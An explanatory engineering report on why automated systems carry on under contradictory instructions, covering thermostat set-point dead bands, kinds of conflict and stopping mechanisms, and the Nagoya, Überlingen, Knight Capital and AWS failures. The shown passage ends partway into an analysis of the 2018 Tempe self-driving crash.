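# Contradictory instructions in automated systems: why they carry on, and how to make them stop

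## What counts as a contradiction, and what counts as a refusal

Automated systems act on instructions that people gave them earlier, such as a thermostat's settings, a trading program's rules, or the flight mode a pilot selected a minute ago. Instructions are contradictory when two or more are in force at once and no single course of action can satisfy them all. This happens easily because the instructions in one system often come from several people. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier noted in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (1998) that software designers run into a wide range of inconsistencies when they collect goals from multiple stakeholders. A system with contradictory instructions often carries on instead of stopping, with consequences that range from wasted energy to fatal crashes.

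A simple contradiction arises when a building controller is set to heat a room whenever the temperature is below 22 °C and to cool it whenever the temperature is above 20 °C. At 21 °C both conditions hold, so the heater and the cooler run at the same time, which raises the energy bill. No error message appears, because both are working correctly.

The heater runs when the temperature is below the heating set point, H, and the cooler runs when it is above the cooling set point, C. Both therefore run at any temperature between C and H, which is possible only if H is higher than C. Setting H to 20 °C and C to 23 °C prevents this, because no room is colder than 20 °C and warmer than 23 °C at the same time. Between those two temperatures neither machine runs, and engineers call this idle range a dead band.

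In practice, H needs to be some distance below C, not merely no higher than C, because many controls ramp up and down over a band around the set point instead of switching cleanly at it. *Manual adjustment of control throttling range for tighter control of space temperature*, a help page from the software maker IES, reports Australian guidance that uses a heating band and a cooling band, each 1 °C wide and centred on its set point, with at least 1 °C between them where neither heating nor cooling runs. This puts the set points at least 2 °C apart.

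Energy standards require a gap between the heating and cooling set points. ASHRAE (2024), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, amended its Standard 90.1, which covers buildings other than low-rise homes, to require separate set points in any control that handles both heating and cooling. The gap must start at 5 °F (3 °C) or more, and nobody may narrow it below 1 °F (0.5 °C). Where a zone has separate thermostats for heating and cooling, the installer must add mechanical stops, limit switches or software to keep their settings from overlapping. There are exceptions for thermostats that a person switches by hand between heating and cooling, and special uses may start at the 1 °F minimum.

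The history behind the amendment is instructive. ASHRAE has required a dead band since 1989, but for decades the rule was only that the control be capable of a 5 °F gap. From 2016 the gap also had to be set at 5 °F at the start. Neither version had a lower limit, and according to the amendment's foreword the gap often ended up smaller. A gap that anyone can close offers little protection. The floor is what makes the contradiction impossible to enter. (ASHRAE has since published a 2025 edition, which takes in 105 addenda according to DiLouie (2026), in *Updated standard sharpens lighting control strategies across building types*, so a designer should check the wording now in force.)

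### Three kinds of contradiction

In the room at 21 °C, the controller executes both commands by running the heater and the cooler. But no action can produce the result that the two settings call for, a room that is both at least 22 °C and at most 20 °C. An instruction here therefore includes its intended outcome as well as the command, because the contradiction can't be found by looking at the commands alone.

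Instructions are logically inconsistent when they contradict each other on their face, such as "oven on" and "oven off" at the same moment. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026), a study of home automation rules, describes a realistic case in which a schedule requires the oven to be on while a temperature-safety rule requires it to be off. Comparing the text of the two rules is enough to find the problem, since both name the same device. Researchers often call this an actuation conflict (an actuator is any part that acts on the world, such as a motor or a valve). *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) finds such conflicts among rules, apps, policies and household appliances.

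Physically incompatible instructions are consistent as written but can't both be carried out. Marghalani and colleagues describe a rule that turns off a living-room smart plug at night and another that turns on a security camera when the residents are away. The camera draws its power through the plug. Neither rule mentions the other's device, so reading them won't reveal the conflict unless the reader also knows how the camera is powered.

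Some instructions are compatible nearly all the time and become contradictory only in particular circumstances, which this report calls the conflict condition. The standard example is a pump in a mine. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, write its two goals in a logic of time, where m stands for methane in the mine, h for high water and p for the pump running:

- whenever m holds, p must be false at the next step (a running pump could set off an explosion);
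- whenever h holds, p must be true at the next step (standing water could flood the mine).

Both goals can be satisfied forever if the water in the mine never rises, but not if high water and methane occur at the same moment, because the pump would have to be both on and off at the next step. Carvalho and colleagues define such a condition with three tests. Given the facts of the domain, the goals and the condition must be logically impossible together. Dropping any one goal must make the remaining goals possible together with the condition. Finally, the condition must not merely restate that the goals fail, since that would be true of any set of goals and of no use to an engineer.

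These kinds of contradiction overlap, as the building example shows. Its settings are logically inconsistent when read as two statements about the room ("at least 22", "at most 20"). As rules for two machines, they are harmless on a cold morning at 15 °C, when only the heater runs, but they have a conflict condition, which is any temperature between 20 and 22 °C. The commands that go out at 21 °C are physically incompatible. All three labels apply, and they are useful because they indicate what a person must know to find the contradiction, whether that is the text of the instructions, the physical layout, or the situations that could arise. This matters a good deal for checking rule sets before anyone switches a system on.

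Not every harmful combination is a contradiction, either. In another case from Marghalani and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor in the entrance hall on its daily run. One rule treats motion there as a sign that somebody is home, and another unlocks the front door when somebody is home during the day, so the door unlocks while the apartment is empty. The system has followed every rule. A check for contradictions would find one only if someone added the unwritten instruction that everybody had in mind, which is to keep the door locked while the apartment is empty.

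### Ambiguous and infeasible instructions

An ambiguous instruction has more than one reasonable reading. INCOSE, the international council of systems engineers, lists clear intent among the qualities that any written requirement should have. ASHRAE's foreword gives an example of an instruction without it. A housekeeper leaves a hotel room's thermostat at 65 °F, and a guest arrives, finds the room chilly and turns the setting to 70 °F. The guest may want heating, or only less cooling. If the thermostat has a very small gap between its heating and cooling set points, the change starts the heater. Raising only the cooling set point would have let the room drift up to 70 °F without heating. The guest's instruction is ambiguous but not contradictory, and the thermostat responds the same way whichever the guest meant.

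An infeasible instruction is impossible to carry out even on its own. "Cool this hall to 16 °C by noon" is infeasible if the cooler is too small for a hot day. The international standard for writing requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has separate clauses for the qualities of a single requirement and the qualities of a set. Modern Requirements, a vendor that summarises the standard, treats feasibility as a quality of each requirement and consistency, meaning that no two requirements contradict each other, as a quality of the set. A reviewer who checks instructions only one at a time can therefore approve a contradiction.

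A rough test for telling the cases apart borrows from Carvalho and colleagues' condition about dropping a goal. If removing one instruction makes the rest possible, the set was contradictory. If an instruction is impossible even on its own, it was infeasible. If two people disagree about whether an action satisfies the instruction, it was probably ambiguous, and the remedy is to ask whoever gave it.

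### Why ordinary software does not notice

A program executes commands without checking whether they agree, unless a programmer wrote that check. If one rule stores "on" in the piece of memory that controls an oven and a second rule then stores "off", the memory holds "off" and keeps no record that the rules conflicted. Programmers call this "last write wins". The outcome depends on timing, so the same two rules may leave the oven off one day and on the next.

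With two devices, neither instruction overwrites the other. The heating control compares the room's temperature with the heating set point, the cooling control compares it with the cooling set point, and neither uses the other's set point, so both machines act at the same time. The missing test can be short. PNNL's *ZoneTempControl*, an automated check from a US national laboratory, subtracts the heating set point from the cooling set point and tests whether the result is greater than 5 °F. But someone has to write the test and run it somewhere that has access to both set points.

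The people in the building may not notice either. FSE (2026), a company with a commercial interest in the subject, makes the plausible point that nobody complains about simultaneous heating and cooling because the room stays comfortable.

Owners who want to detect simultaneous heating and cooling buy separate diagnostic software. A fault list from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2023) includes "simultaneous" as a separate fault mode, next to "stuck" and "leakage". It is harder to establish how often this fault occurs. Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, gathered reports from such software on 3,660 air-handling units, the large machines that condition a building's air and blow it through the ducts. On an average day, 40% of the units had at least one reported fault. That figure includes every type of fault,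 even broken sensors, so it does not show how many units heat and cool at once. The sample may also understate how common faults are in commercial buildings generally, since owners who pay for diagnostics probably run better buildings than most. Eighteen types of fault persisted for more than a fifth of the monitored time on the units that had them. Crowe and colleagues could not tell why. Operators may have judged those faults minor or found them too expensive to fix, but in either case, reporting a fault to a person does not by itself stop the machine.

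### The vocabulary of stopping

People outside engineering tend to use "the off switch" to mean any of several devices that can respond to a contradiction. These devices differ in what triggers them and in what happens after that.

| Term | What triggers it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal path | The system's own check on an instruction | The system declines or suspends the instruction and reports why |
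| Precedence rule | A conflict between two instructions | One instruction yields, according to a ranking that the designers fixed in advance, and the system carries on with the other |
| Interlock | An attempt at a forbidden combination of actions | A device or check makes the combination impossible |
| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity that crosses a limit | Activity halts automatically, whichever instruction caused it |
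| Kill switch | An order from an authorised person, or from a monitor acting for one | The system stops |
| Safe state | A refusal, a halt or a stop order | The system enters a condition that it can hold without causing serious harm |

The mine pump shows how a precedence rule can be written into the goals themselves. Carvalho and colleagues give two repairs that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. One changes the water goal to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane", which gives the methane goal precedence but leaves a risk of flooding. The other changes the methane goal to "stop the pump when there is methane and the water is not high", which gives the water goal precedence but leaves a risk of explosion. Both remove the contradiction completely, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either.

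ASHRAE's amendment also contains a precedence rule, though it doesn't use the term. When someone changes one set point, the other may move only as far as needed to preserve the minimum gap. So if the cooling set point is 20 °C and someone raises the heating set point to 22 °C, the thermostat may raise the cooling set point to 22.5 °C. The newer setting takes precedence, which resembles "last write wins", but here somebody chose the rule and the two settings still make sense together.

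The Washington Administrative Code, in *WAC 51-11C-40341 Section C403.4.1*, requires interlocks on certain outside doors. Once a door has been open for five minutes, a switch must automatically disable the heating and cooling in that zone, or move their set points so far apart (55 °F or lower for heating, 85 °F or higher for cooling) that neither is likely to run.

None of these is a refusal path, because the person at the thermostat is given no reason. A thermostat with a refusal path would leave the setting unchanged and display something like "heating cannot go above 19 while cooling is at 20". ASHRAE partly addresses this by requiring a thermostat that displays set points to show either both of them or the active one with its mode, so an occupant can at least see whether the dial controls heating or cooling.

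A circuit breaker in the same building might cut off both machines once they had run together for ten minutes. It needs no model of the instructions, so it can catch a contradiction that nobody foresaw. But it acts only after the trouble has started, and only if the trouble affects the quantity it measures. It can also produce a false stop, which is a halt or refusal when the instruction was sound. The Washington code generally forbids simultaneous heating and cooling in neighbouring zones with a large opening between them, but permits cooling in the middle of a building while the outer rooms are heated, provided that the middle is at least 5 °F warmer. A breaker that tripped on any overlap between heating and cooling would shut down a building that was operating as the code allows.

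### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Designers can easily overlook that a safe state is sometimes safe only for a limited time. Turning both machines off is safe for an office in mild weather, but in a hard frost the pipes will eventually freeze, so an engineer may choose a heating valve that springs open when the power fails. In the mine with high water and methane, turning the pump off avoids an explosion, but it is safe only until the water becomes dangerous. A designer who relies on a safe state should know how long it lasts.

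A fail-safe system stops, or otherwise goes to its safe state, when something in it breaks. The spring in the valve works this way, with no need for power or a decision. A fail-operational system, such as an aircraft in flight, has to keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Designers usually add spare parts that can take over, such as a second computer or power supply.

Fail-safe design and redundancy both guard against faults, but instructions can contradict each other when nothing is faulty. The heater and the cooler that both run at 21 °C are working properly, so a fail-safe design that waits for a fault will never act. A second controller with the same two settings would also run both machines. An airliner crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after its crew and its autopilot had worked against each other, and the crew could not have switched everything off in the air. In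 a system like that, a refusal path has to decline one instruction and keep flying the aircraft with the others.

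## Reconstructing four failures

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R flying from Taipei, crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japanese investigators reconstructed the accident almost second by second. It is close to a pure case of contradictory instructions, because a pilot and an autopilot were moving two parts of the same tail in opposite directions. Three later failures are less clear-cut: a mid-air collision over southern Germany, a runaway trading program that cost its owner more than $460 million, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business. For each failure, it helps to ask which instructions conflicted, who or what had access to both, what might have stopped the system, and what people changed afterwards.

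### Nagoya, 1994

Two surfaces on the tail control whether an airliner's nose points up or down. The elevator is a hinged flap at the back that moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. The horizontal stabilizer, in front of it, is larger and tilts as a whole. Pilots and autopilots tilt it, which is called trimming, so that nobody has to hold a steady push or pull on the wheel. In normal flight the two surfaces stay roughly in line. If they are far out of line, the stabilizer has the greater effect, because on this aircraft the whole assembly has about three times the area of the elevator alone.

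According to Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever 100 seconds before impact, at about 1,070 feet. He was flying the approach by hand, at night and in good weather. The lever selects go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. Thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path to the runway. The captain noticed within five seconds and told him to disengage it. But thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot, or whether the other one knew. They may have hoped that the autopilots would bring the aircraft back to the landing path. But the aircraft was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too.

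From that moment two incompatible instructions were in force. The first officer, on the captain's orders, was pushing the wheel forward to descend to the runway, while the autopilots had a standing command to climb. An autopilot normally moves the elevator through a motor, but a hard enough push on the wheel disconnects that motor mechanically, so the first officer controlled the elevator while the autopilots still controlled the stabilizer. In about 18 seconds they tilted the stabilizer from −5.3° to about −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, as he pushed the elevator further nose-down.

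| Local time | Event | Stabilizer (minus is nose-up) | Elevator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | −5.3° | 0° to 1° nose-down |
| 20:14:18 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode | −5.3° | 3.5° nose-down |
| 20:14:37 | Stabilizer reaches the end of its travel | −12.3° | 8.5° nose-down |
| 20:14:57 | Stall protection adds thrust | −12.3° | 9.9° nose-down |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over the controls | −12.3° | Close to its nose-down limit |

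At first the two movements cancelled each other out. When the first officer reduced thrust, the aircraft started to descend as he wanted, so the landing still looked possible. From about 20:14:30 the stabilizer's effect exceeded the elevator's, and the nose began to rise although he was still pushing.

The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 20:14:49, after roughly 30 seconds of opposition. That ended the contradiction, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it. He told the captain that he still couldn't push the nose down. Eight seconds later another automatic system, called alpha floor, made things worse. It protects the A300 against stalling by applying full thrust when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. This is sensible in most situations, but the engines hang below the wing, so full thrust also lifts the nose. With the stabilizer already at its limit,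 the elevator could not hold the nose down.

The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and cut the thrust, but the nose kept rising. He then gave up the landing and applied full thrust to climb away. The aircraft pitched up to more than 52°, lost speed, stalled at about 1,730 feet and fell beside the runway.

Neither pilot had all the information. The first officer could feel abnormally strong resistance in the wheel but did not report it. The captain could read the mode on his display, and he pointed out twice during those 30 seconds that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but he could not feel the resistance until he took the controls. Neither seems to have realised where the stabilizer was. Indicators and trim wheels on the console between the seats showed its position, but they were out of view for a pilot looking ahead at a runway, and the cockpit was dark.

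The first officer also had a switch on his control wheel that normally trims the stabilizer. The voice recorder picked up its sound three times during the opposition, but the switch had no effect because the aircraft disables it while an autopilot is engaged. The switch would have worked once he had disconnected the autopilots. By then the captain was about to take over, and he used it only in short bursts, apparently because he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was.

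The aircraft's equipment was better placed to detect the contradiction. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, a force of more than 15 kg on the control wheel disconnected the autopilot in every mode except land and go-around. In those two modes, a pilot could override the autopilot's control of the elevator, but no amount of force would stop it from trimming. An Airbus bulletin of 1991, which the commission reprinted, put the push needed to override the elevator at roughly 20 kg at low speed. So in almost any other mode, the first officer would have switched the autopilots off before he pushed hard enough to override them. The aircraft had a refusal path, but the designers had excluded the mode in which the crew needed it.

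An alarm might also have helped. The original design sounded a warning whenever the stabilizer moved, in both automatic and manual flight. British regulators asked for fewer warnings during automatic landings, when the alarm sounded too often. Airbus responded by removing the warning whenever an autopilot was in command. The commission thought a continuous warning would have led the crew to suspect a problem and check the system. That seems likely, though a crew under this much stress might have missed the warning too.

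#### The crew's errors

The crew made serious mistakes. The first officer triggered the lever, and nobody announced that the autopilots were on. Neither pilot knew how to leave go-around mode, which required selecting one new mode for the aircraft's direction and another for its vertical path. The commission inferred that somebody pressed only the land mode button, which cannot cancel a go-around. When this failed, the first officer didn't tell the captain. The captain's instructions were vague ("disengage it"), and he didn't check whether the first officer had carried them out. He kept giving orders about the controls while the first officer flew, and he took over too late.

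He may also have believed that overriding an autopilot was harmless. The commission thought he might have drawn the wrong lesson from flying the Boeing 747. While the autopilot is picking up the landing path, the A300 lets pilots help it by applying some force to the wheel, so pushing against the autopilot was not always wrong.

The flight manual described the override as a safety device for use when the autopilot behaves abnormally, but it also cautioned against working against the autopilot in land and go-around modes. The commission noted that pilots might read this as both a recommendation and a prohibition, because the manual gave no criterion for when to override. A pilot who suspected a faulty autopilot would find support in the manual for pushing against it.

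Training was also inconsistent. After an incident at Moscow in 1991, the simulator course in France added an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around. The first officer's 1992 training record has a mark beside that exercise, but the commission could not find out what he had practised. The captain trained in Thailand on a different simulator, with a checklist that did not include the exercise.

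The Japanese commission named twelve contributing factors. Most concern the crew, but they also include the missing warning, the badly matched stall protection, and a modification that the airline had not installed and the manufacturer had not made mandatory. The FAA's description of the investigation as focused primarily on the crew's errors is therefore only partly fair. The best argument against blaming the crew alone is that other crews had fought the same kind of autopilot before.

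#### Three warnings

An appendix to the commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) describes three earlier incidents. In March 1985 an A300-600 was descending on autopilot. When it reached the altitude the crew had selected, the autopilot began to hold that altitude. The crew evidently thought the autopilot was off and kept pushing the nose down. The stabilizer ran to its nose-up limit and the elevators to their nose-down limit, and the nose rose to 24° before the crew recovered.

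The Helsinki incident in January 1989 was more like the Nagoya accident. The captain of an older A300 accidentally triggered the go levers at 860 feet, then pushed against the climb because a sudden pull-up might have been unpleasant for the passengers. The stabilizer had moved to 8° nose-up by the time the autopilot disengaged. When he later decided to go around, the extra thrust lifted the nose to 35.5° and the speed dropped to 94 knots. The crew recovered by trimming manually.

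In February 1991, air traffic control in Moscow told the crew of an Airbus A310 to go around. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the wheel forward to soften the climb, while the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-up. The stabilizer was still far nose-up when the autopilot eventually disengaged. The nose rose to 88° and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed repeatedly, reaching 11,755 feet on its fourth climb. The crew, who thought the autopilot was still on, regained control partly by unintentionally operating the electric trim.

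Airbus responded to these incidents, but slowly and each time rather narrowly. Three years after the 1985 incident it introduced the 15 kg disconnection, which did not apply in go-around mode or during the last part of an automatic landing. The next two incidents both happened in go-around mode. Airbus added cautions to the manual and sent messages to airlines. On 24 June 1993, more than eight years after the first incident, it issued a service bulletin that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet.

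Airbus classed that bulletin as "Recommended", the second of four grades, below "Mandatory" and above "Desirable" and "Optional". China Airlines received it in July 1993, judged that it was not urgent, and planned to modify each flight control computer when it next went away for repair. The plan had some basis, since the airline had sent four of these computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. But it sent none between the date of the bulletin and the crash, so it modified none. The commission found that the "Recommended" label and the lack of a clear explanation of the earlier incidents had considerably influenced the airline's decision.

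The commission also concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of this situation. The altitudes support this conclusion. The opposition lasted from about 1,040 feet down to about 700 feet, which is above the modification's lower limit even allowing for the different altimeter it used.

#### What changed after Nagoya

Taiwan's aviation authority ordered China Airlines to make the modification one week after the accident, and the airline finished in September 1994. French regulators made it compulsory in August, with 24 months to comply. The FAA required it in November and gave operators 60 days.

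The commission warned that a modified aircraft can still go out of trim in the same way if a pilot pushes against the autopilot during a go-around below 400 feet. It recommended that Airbus let crews take over safely at any altitude and in any phase of flight by applying enough force to the wheel. It also asked for protection against the out-of-trim condition and a direct warning when the stabilizer approaches it. The US National Transportation Safety Board made similar recommendations. According to the FAA, this accident and others like it led the agency to re-examine how it certifies autopilots, and it later rewrote its autopilot regulation.

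### Überlingen, 2002

At Überlingen, both conflicting orders went to people. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided with a Boeing 757 freighter above the town, on Lake Constance, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, published its report in 2004.

The two aircraft were both at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. When two equipped aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

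The controller noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and about seven seconds later their TCAS ordered a climb. The Boeing's TCAS ordered a descent, which its pilots followed. The Tupolev's crew had already started down, and they kept descending when the controller repeated his instruction. Both aircraft were therefore descending, and they collided a little over half a minute after the first TCAS orders.

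Only the Tupolev's crew received both instructions, and their copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The controller had no display of TCAS orders, so he did not know that he was contradicting one. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller was dealing with another aircraft at a second workstation and did not take it in. TCAS cannot receive a controller's spoken instructions.

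Several safeguards that could have prevented the contradiction were missing or impaired. One controller was covering two workstations because his colleague was on a break. Maintenance had degraded the system that would have alerted him to the conflict. It had also cut off the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who saw the danger on their own equipment, couldn't reach Zurich.

Once the crew had two opposite orders, though, they needed a clear rule about which to follow. The BFU counted their descent against the TCAS order among the immediate causes, but it also found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as a main defence against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, so a crew that obeyed the controller could reasonably think they were following the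 manual.

There had been a warning here too. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller, who had confused their flight numbers, told one to descend while its TCAS ordered a climb. That crew also followed the controller, but they saw the other aircraft in time to dive beneath it. The dive injured many people on board. In November 2003, more than a year after Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its procedures to include a precedence rule, which requires pilots to follow a TCAS order even when a controller says the opposite. A later version of the TCAS software was also better at reversing its orders when one of the two aircraft didn't comply.

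### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

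The program at fault was an order router called SMARS. It split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. The router once had a function called Power Peg, which a particular flag (a yes-or-no marker) in an order switched on. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold, and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer detect when a parent order was complete, but this did no harm as long as it stayed switched off.

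In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for retail investors, and Knight wrote code to take part. The programmers reused Power Peg's old flag to switch on the new function, and intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

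When the market opened on 1 August, a "yes" in the flag therefore meant "use the new retail program" on seven servers and "run Power Peg" on the eighth. The seven processed their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders with the flag set, and it kept sending child orders for each of them however many shares Knight had already traded. The SEC's legal order lists 4 million executions, nearly 19,000 for each parent order and about 1,500 a second. (The agency's press release, SEC (2013), less precisely gives more than 4 million orders.) The trades involved 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

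Here the same flag had different meanings on different servers, which makes this a less pure case of contradiction than Nagoya. Each server had one meaning for the flag and did what its code specified, so a check for contradictory commands inside any one machine would have found nothing. The conflict appears only when someone compares the eighth server with the other seven, or with what the programmers intended. A customer's order for a fixed number of shares arguably contradicts a function that never stops buying, but by then the router had no working count to compare with the order. As at Nagoya, the system carried on at full speed, with no means of refusing.

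Knight had the information it needed to notice the problem. Another part of its order system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system also sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Different orders, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered the emails, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and according to the SEC, staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

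The emails were a less obvious warning than they can seem. A message that an obsolete function is disabled sounds unimportant, or even like good news. To see the problem, a reader would have had to know that no current order should be calling Power Peg.

The SEC thought that either a second technician's check of the installation or a retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have prevented the event. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have caught the fault even if nobody knew about the flag, because millions of child orders cannot correspond to 212 parent orders. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could also have stopped the trading sooner.

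Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router behaved abnormally. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but the firm had no rules for handling a serious incident, and it relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, and new parent orders were still arriving with the flag set, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

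Reverting to the previous version of a program is a standard response to a bad update, and under pressure it must have looked like the cautious choice. It was the wrong choice because incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning, and removing the new code restored the old meaning on every server. The safe first step was to disconnect the router from the market. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to do this.

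Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred. Airbus responded similarly to the 1985 incident.

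Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle what the SEC called its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on market access. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, its order routers, its incident procedures, and whether its capital limits could automatically block orders before they reached the market. By then Knight was no longer an independent company, having merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

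### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

In the most recent of the four cases, both instructions came from copies of the same program. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing to other companies, including a database called DynamoDB. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Late on 19 October 2025, the directory entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia became empty. The database was still there, but programs that looked it up got no address.

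AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours. DynamoDB itself had elevated errors for nearly three of those hours, but the effects spread much further because other AWS products depend on the database. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage affected most services in AWS's most popular region, including the launch of new virtual servers.

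A large service has many machines behind one name, and the list of machines changes constantly, so AWS had automated the directory entries. One program, the DNS Planner, produced plans specifying which addresses each name should have. A second, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans, and AWS ran several copies of it for redundancy.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that it was newer than the one already in place. The Enactors also had a cleanup routine that deleted old plans. Together, these measures normally kept the directory current. But the Enactor made the check only once, at the start, and didn't repeat it when it reached each entry.

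On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was new enough, then got stuck partway through applying it. Meanwhile a second Enactor quickly applied a much newer plan. When the slow Enactor reached the DynamoDB entry, it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the slow Enactor's check was stale by then. The second Enactor's cleanup routine then deleted the old plan, which also removed that plan's addresses from the directory and left the DynamoDB entry with none.

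The contradiction was between "apply this plan" and "delete this plan". The two are compatible as long as the plan being deleted is not the one in use, which must have been true on nearly every occasion before. The conflict condition was an Enactor so slow that its plan became obsolete before it finished. The outage was more like the mine pump than Knight Capital, because both rules were sound and conflicted only through rare timing. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order.

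Neither Enactor had all the relevant information when it acted. The slow one relied on a comparison that had been correct earlier. The fast one treated the old plan as disposable without checking whether the directory was now using it. The directory entry showed which plan was current, and either Enactor could have checked it again just before acting. Adding more Enactors would not have helped, and might have made the unlucky order of events more likely.

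Several simple safeguards could have interrupted the sequence. The slow Enactor could have compared its plan with the current one again right before each change, and stopped if its own was older. The cleanup routine could have skipped any plan in use. Or a final check could have blocked an empty list of addresses from being published for a major service, regardless of the plans. This last safeguard is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the race. It would occasionally block a deletion that engineers intended, but they could then confirm it by hand.

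Deleting the plan in use left the Enactors unable to apply new plans, so AWS's engineers had to restore the entry manually. Some services that depended on DynamoDB took many more hours to recover. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them on again.

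## Why a way to refuse is often left out

Many automated systems do refuse instructions. A switch on an outside door can turn off the heating when somebody leaves the door open, and the autopilots at Nagoya would have disconnected under a hard push in almost any other mode. Even a system with a fatal gap may refuse in other situations. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car would not drive itself outside the routes Uber had mapped, and it returned control at once if the operator braked, steered or unbuckled the seat belt. But it did not brake hard in the last second before the collision. Engineers evidently know how to build refusals, so the question is why they leave them out at particular points.

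A system may lack a way to refuse because no part of it has access to both instructions. The designers may want a person to decide, or they may worry about false stops. Stopping may be dangerous, or perhaps nobody has the authority or the duty to order a stop. Some of these are technical limits, but many are choices, and the Tempe crash involved three of them.

### The Tempe crash

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was travelling at about 44 mph as a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change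 discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. The system did not calculate that she was in the car's path, and that the car could no longer steer around her, until 1.2 seconds before impact.

For this car, refusing meant braking hard instead of continuing along its route. Uber's design limited this in two ways. The system first held off braking for one second, a pause called "action suppression", while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was doing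 39 mph when it hit her.

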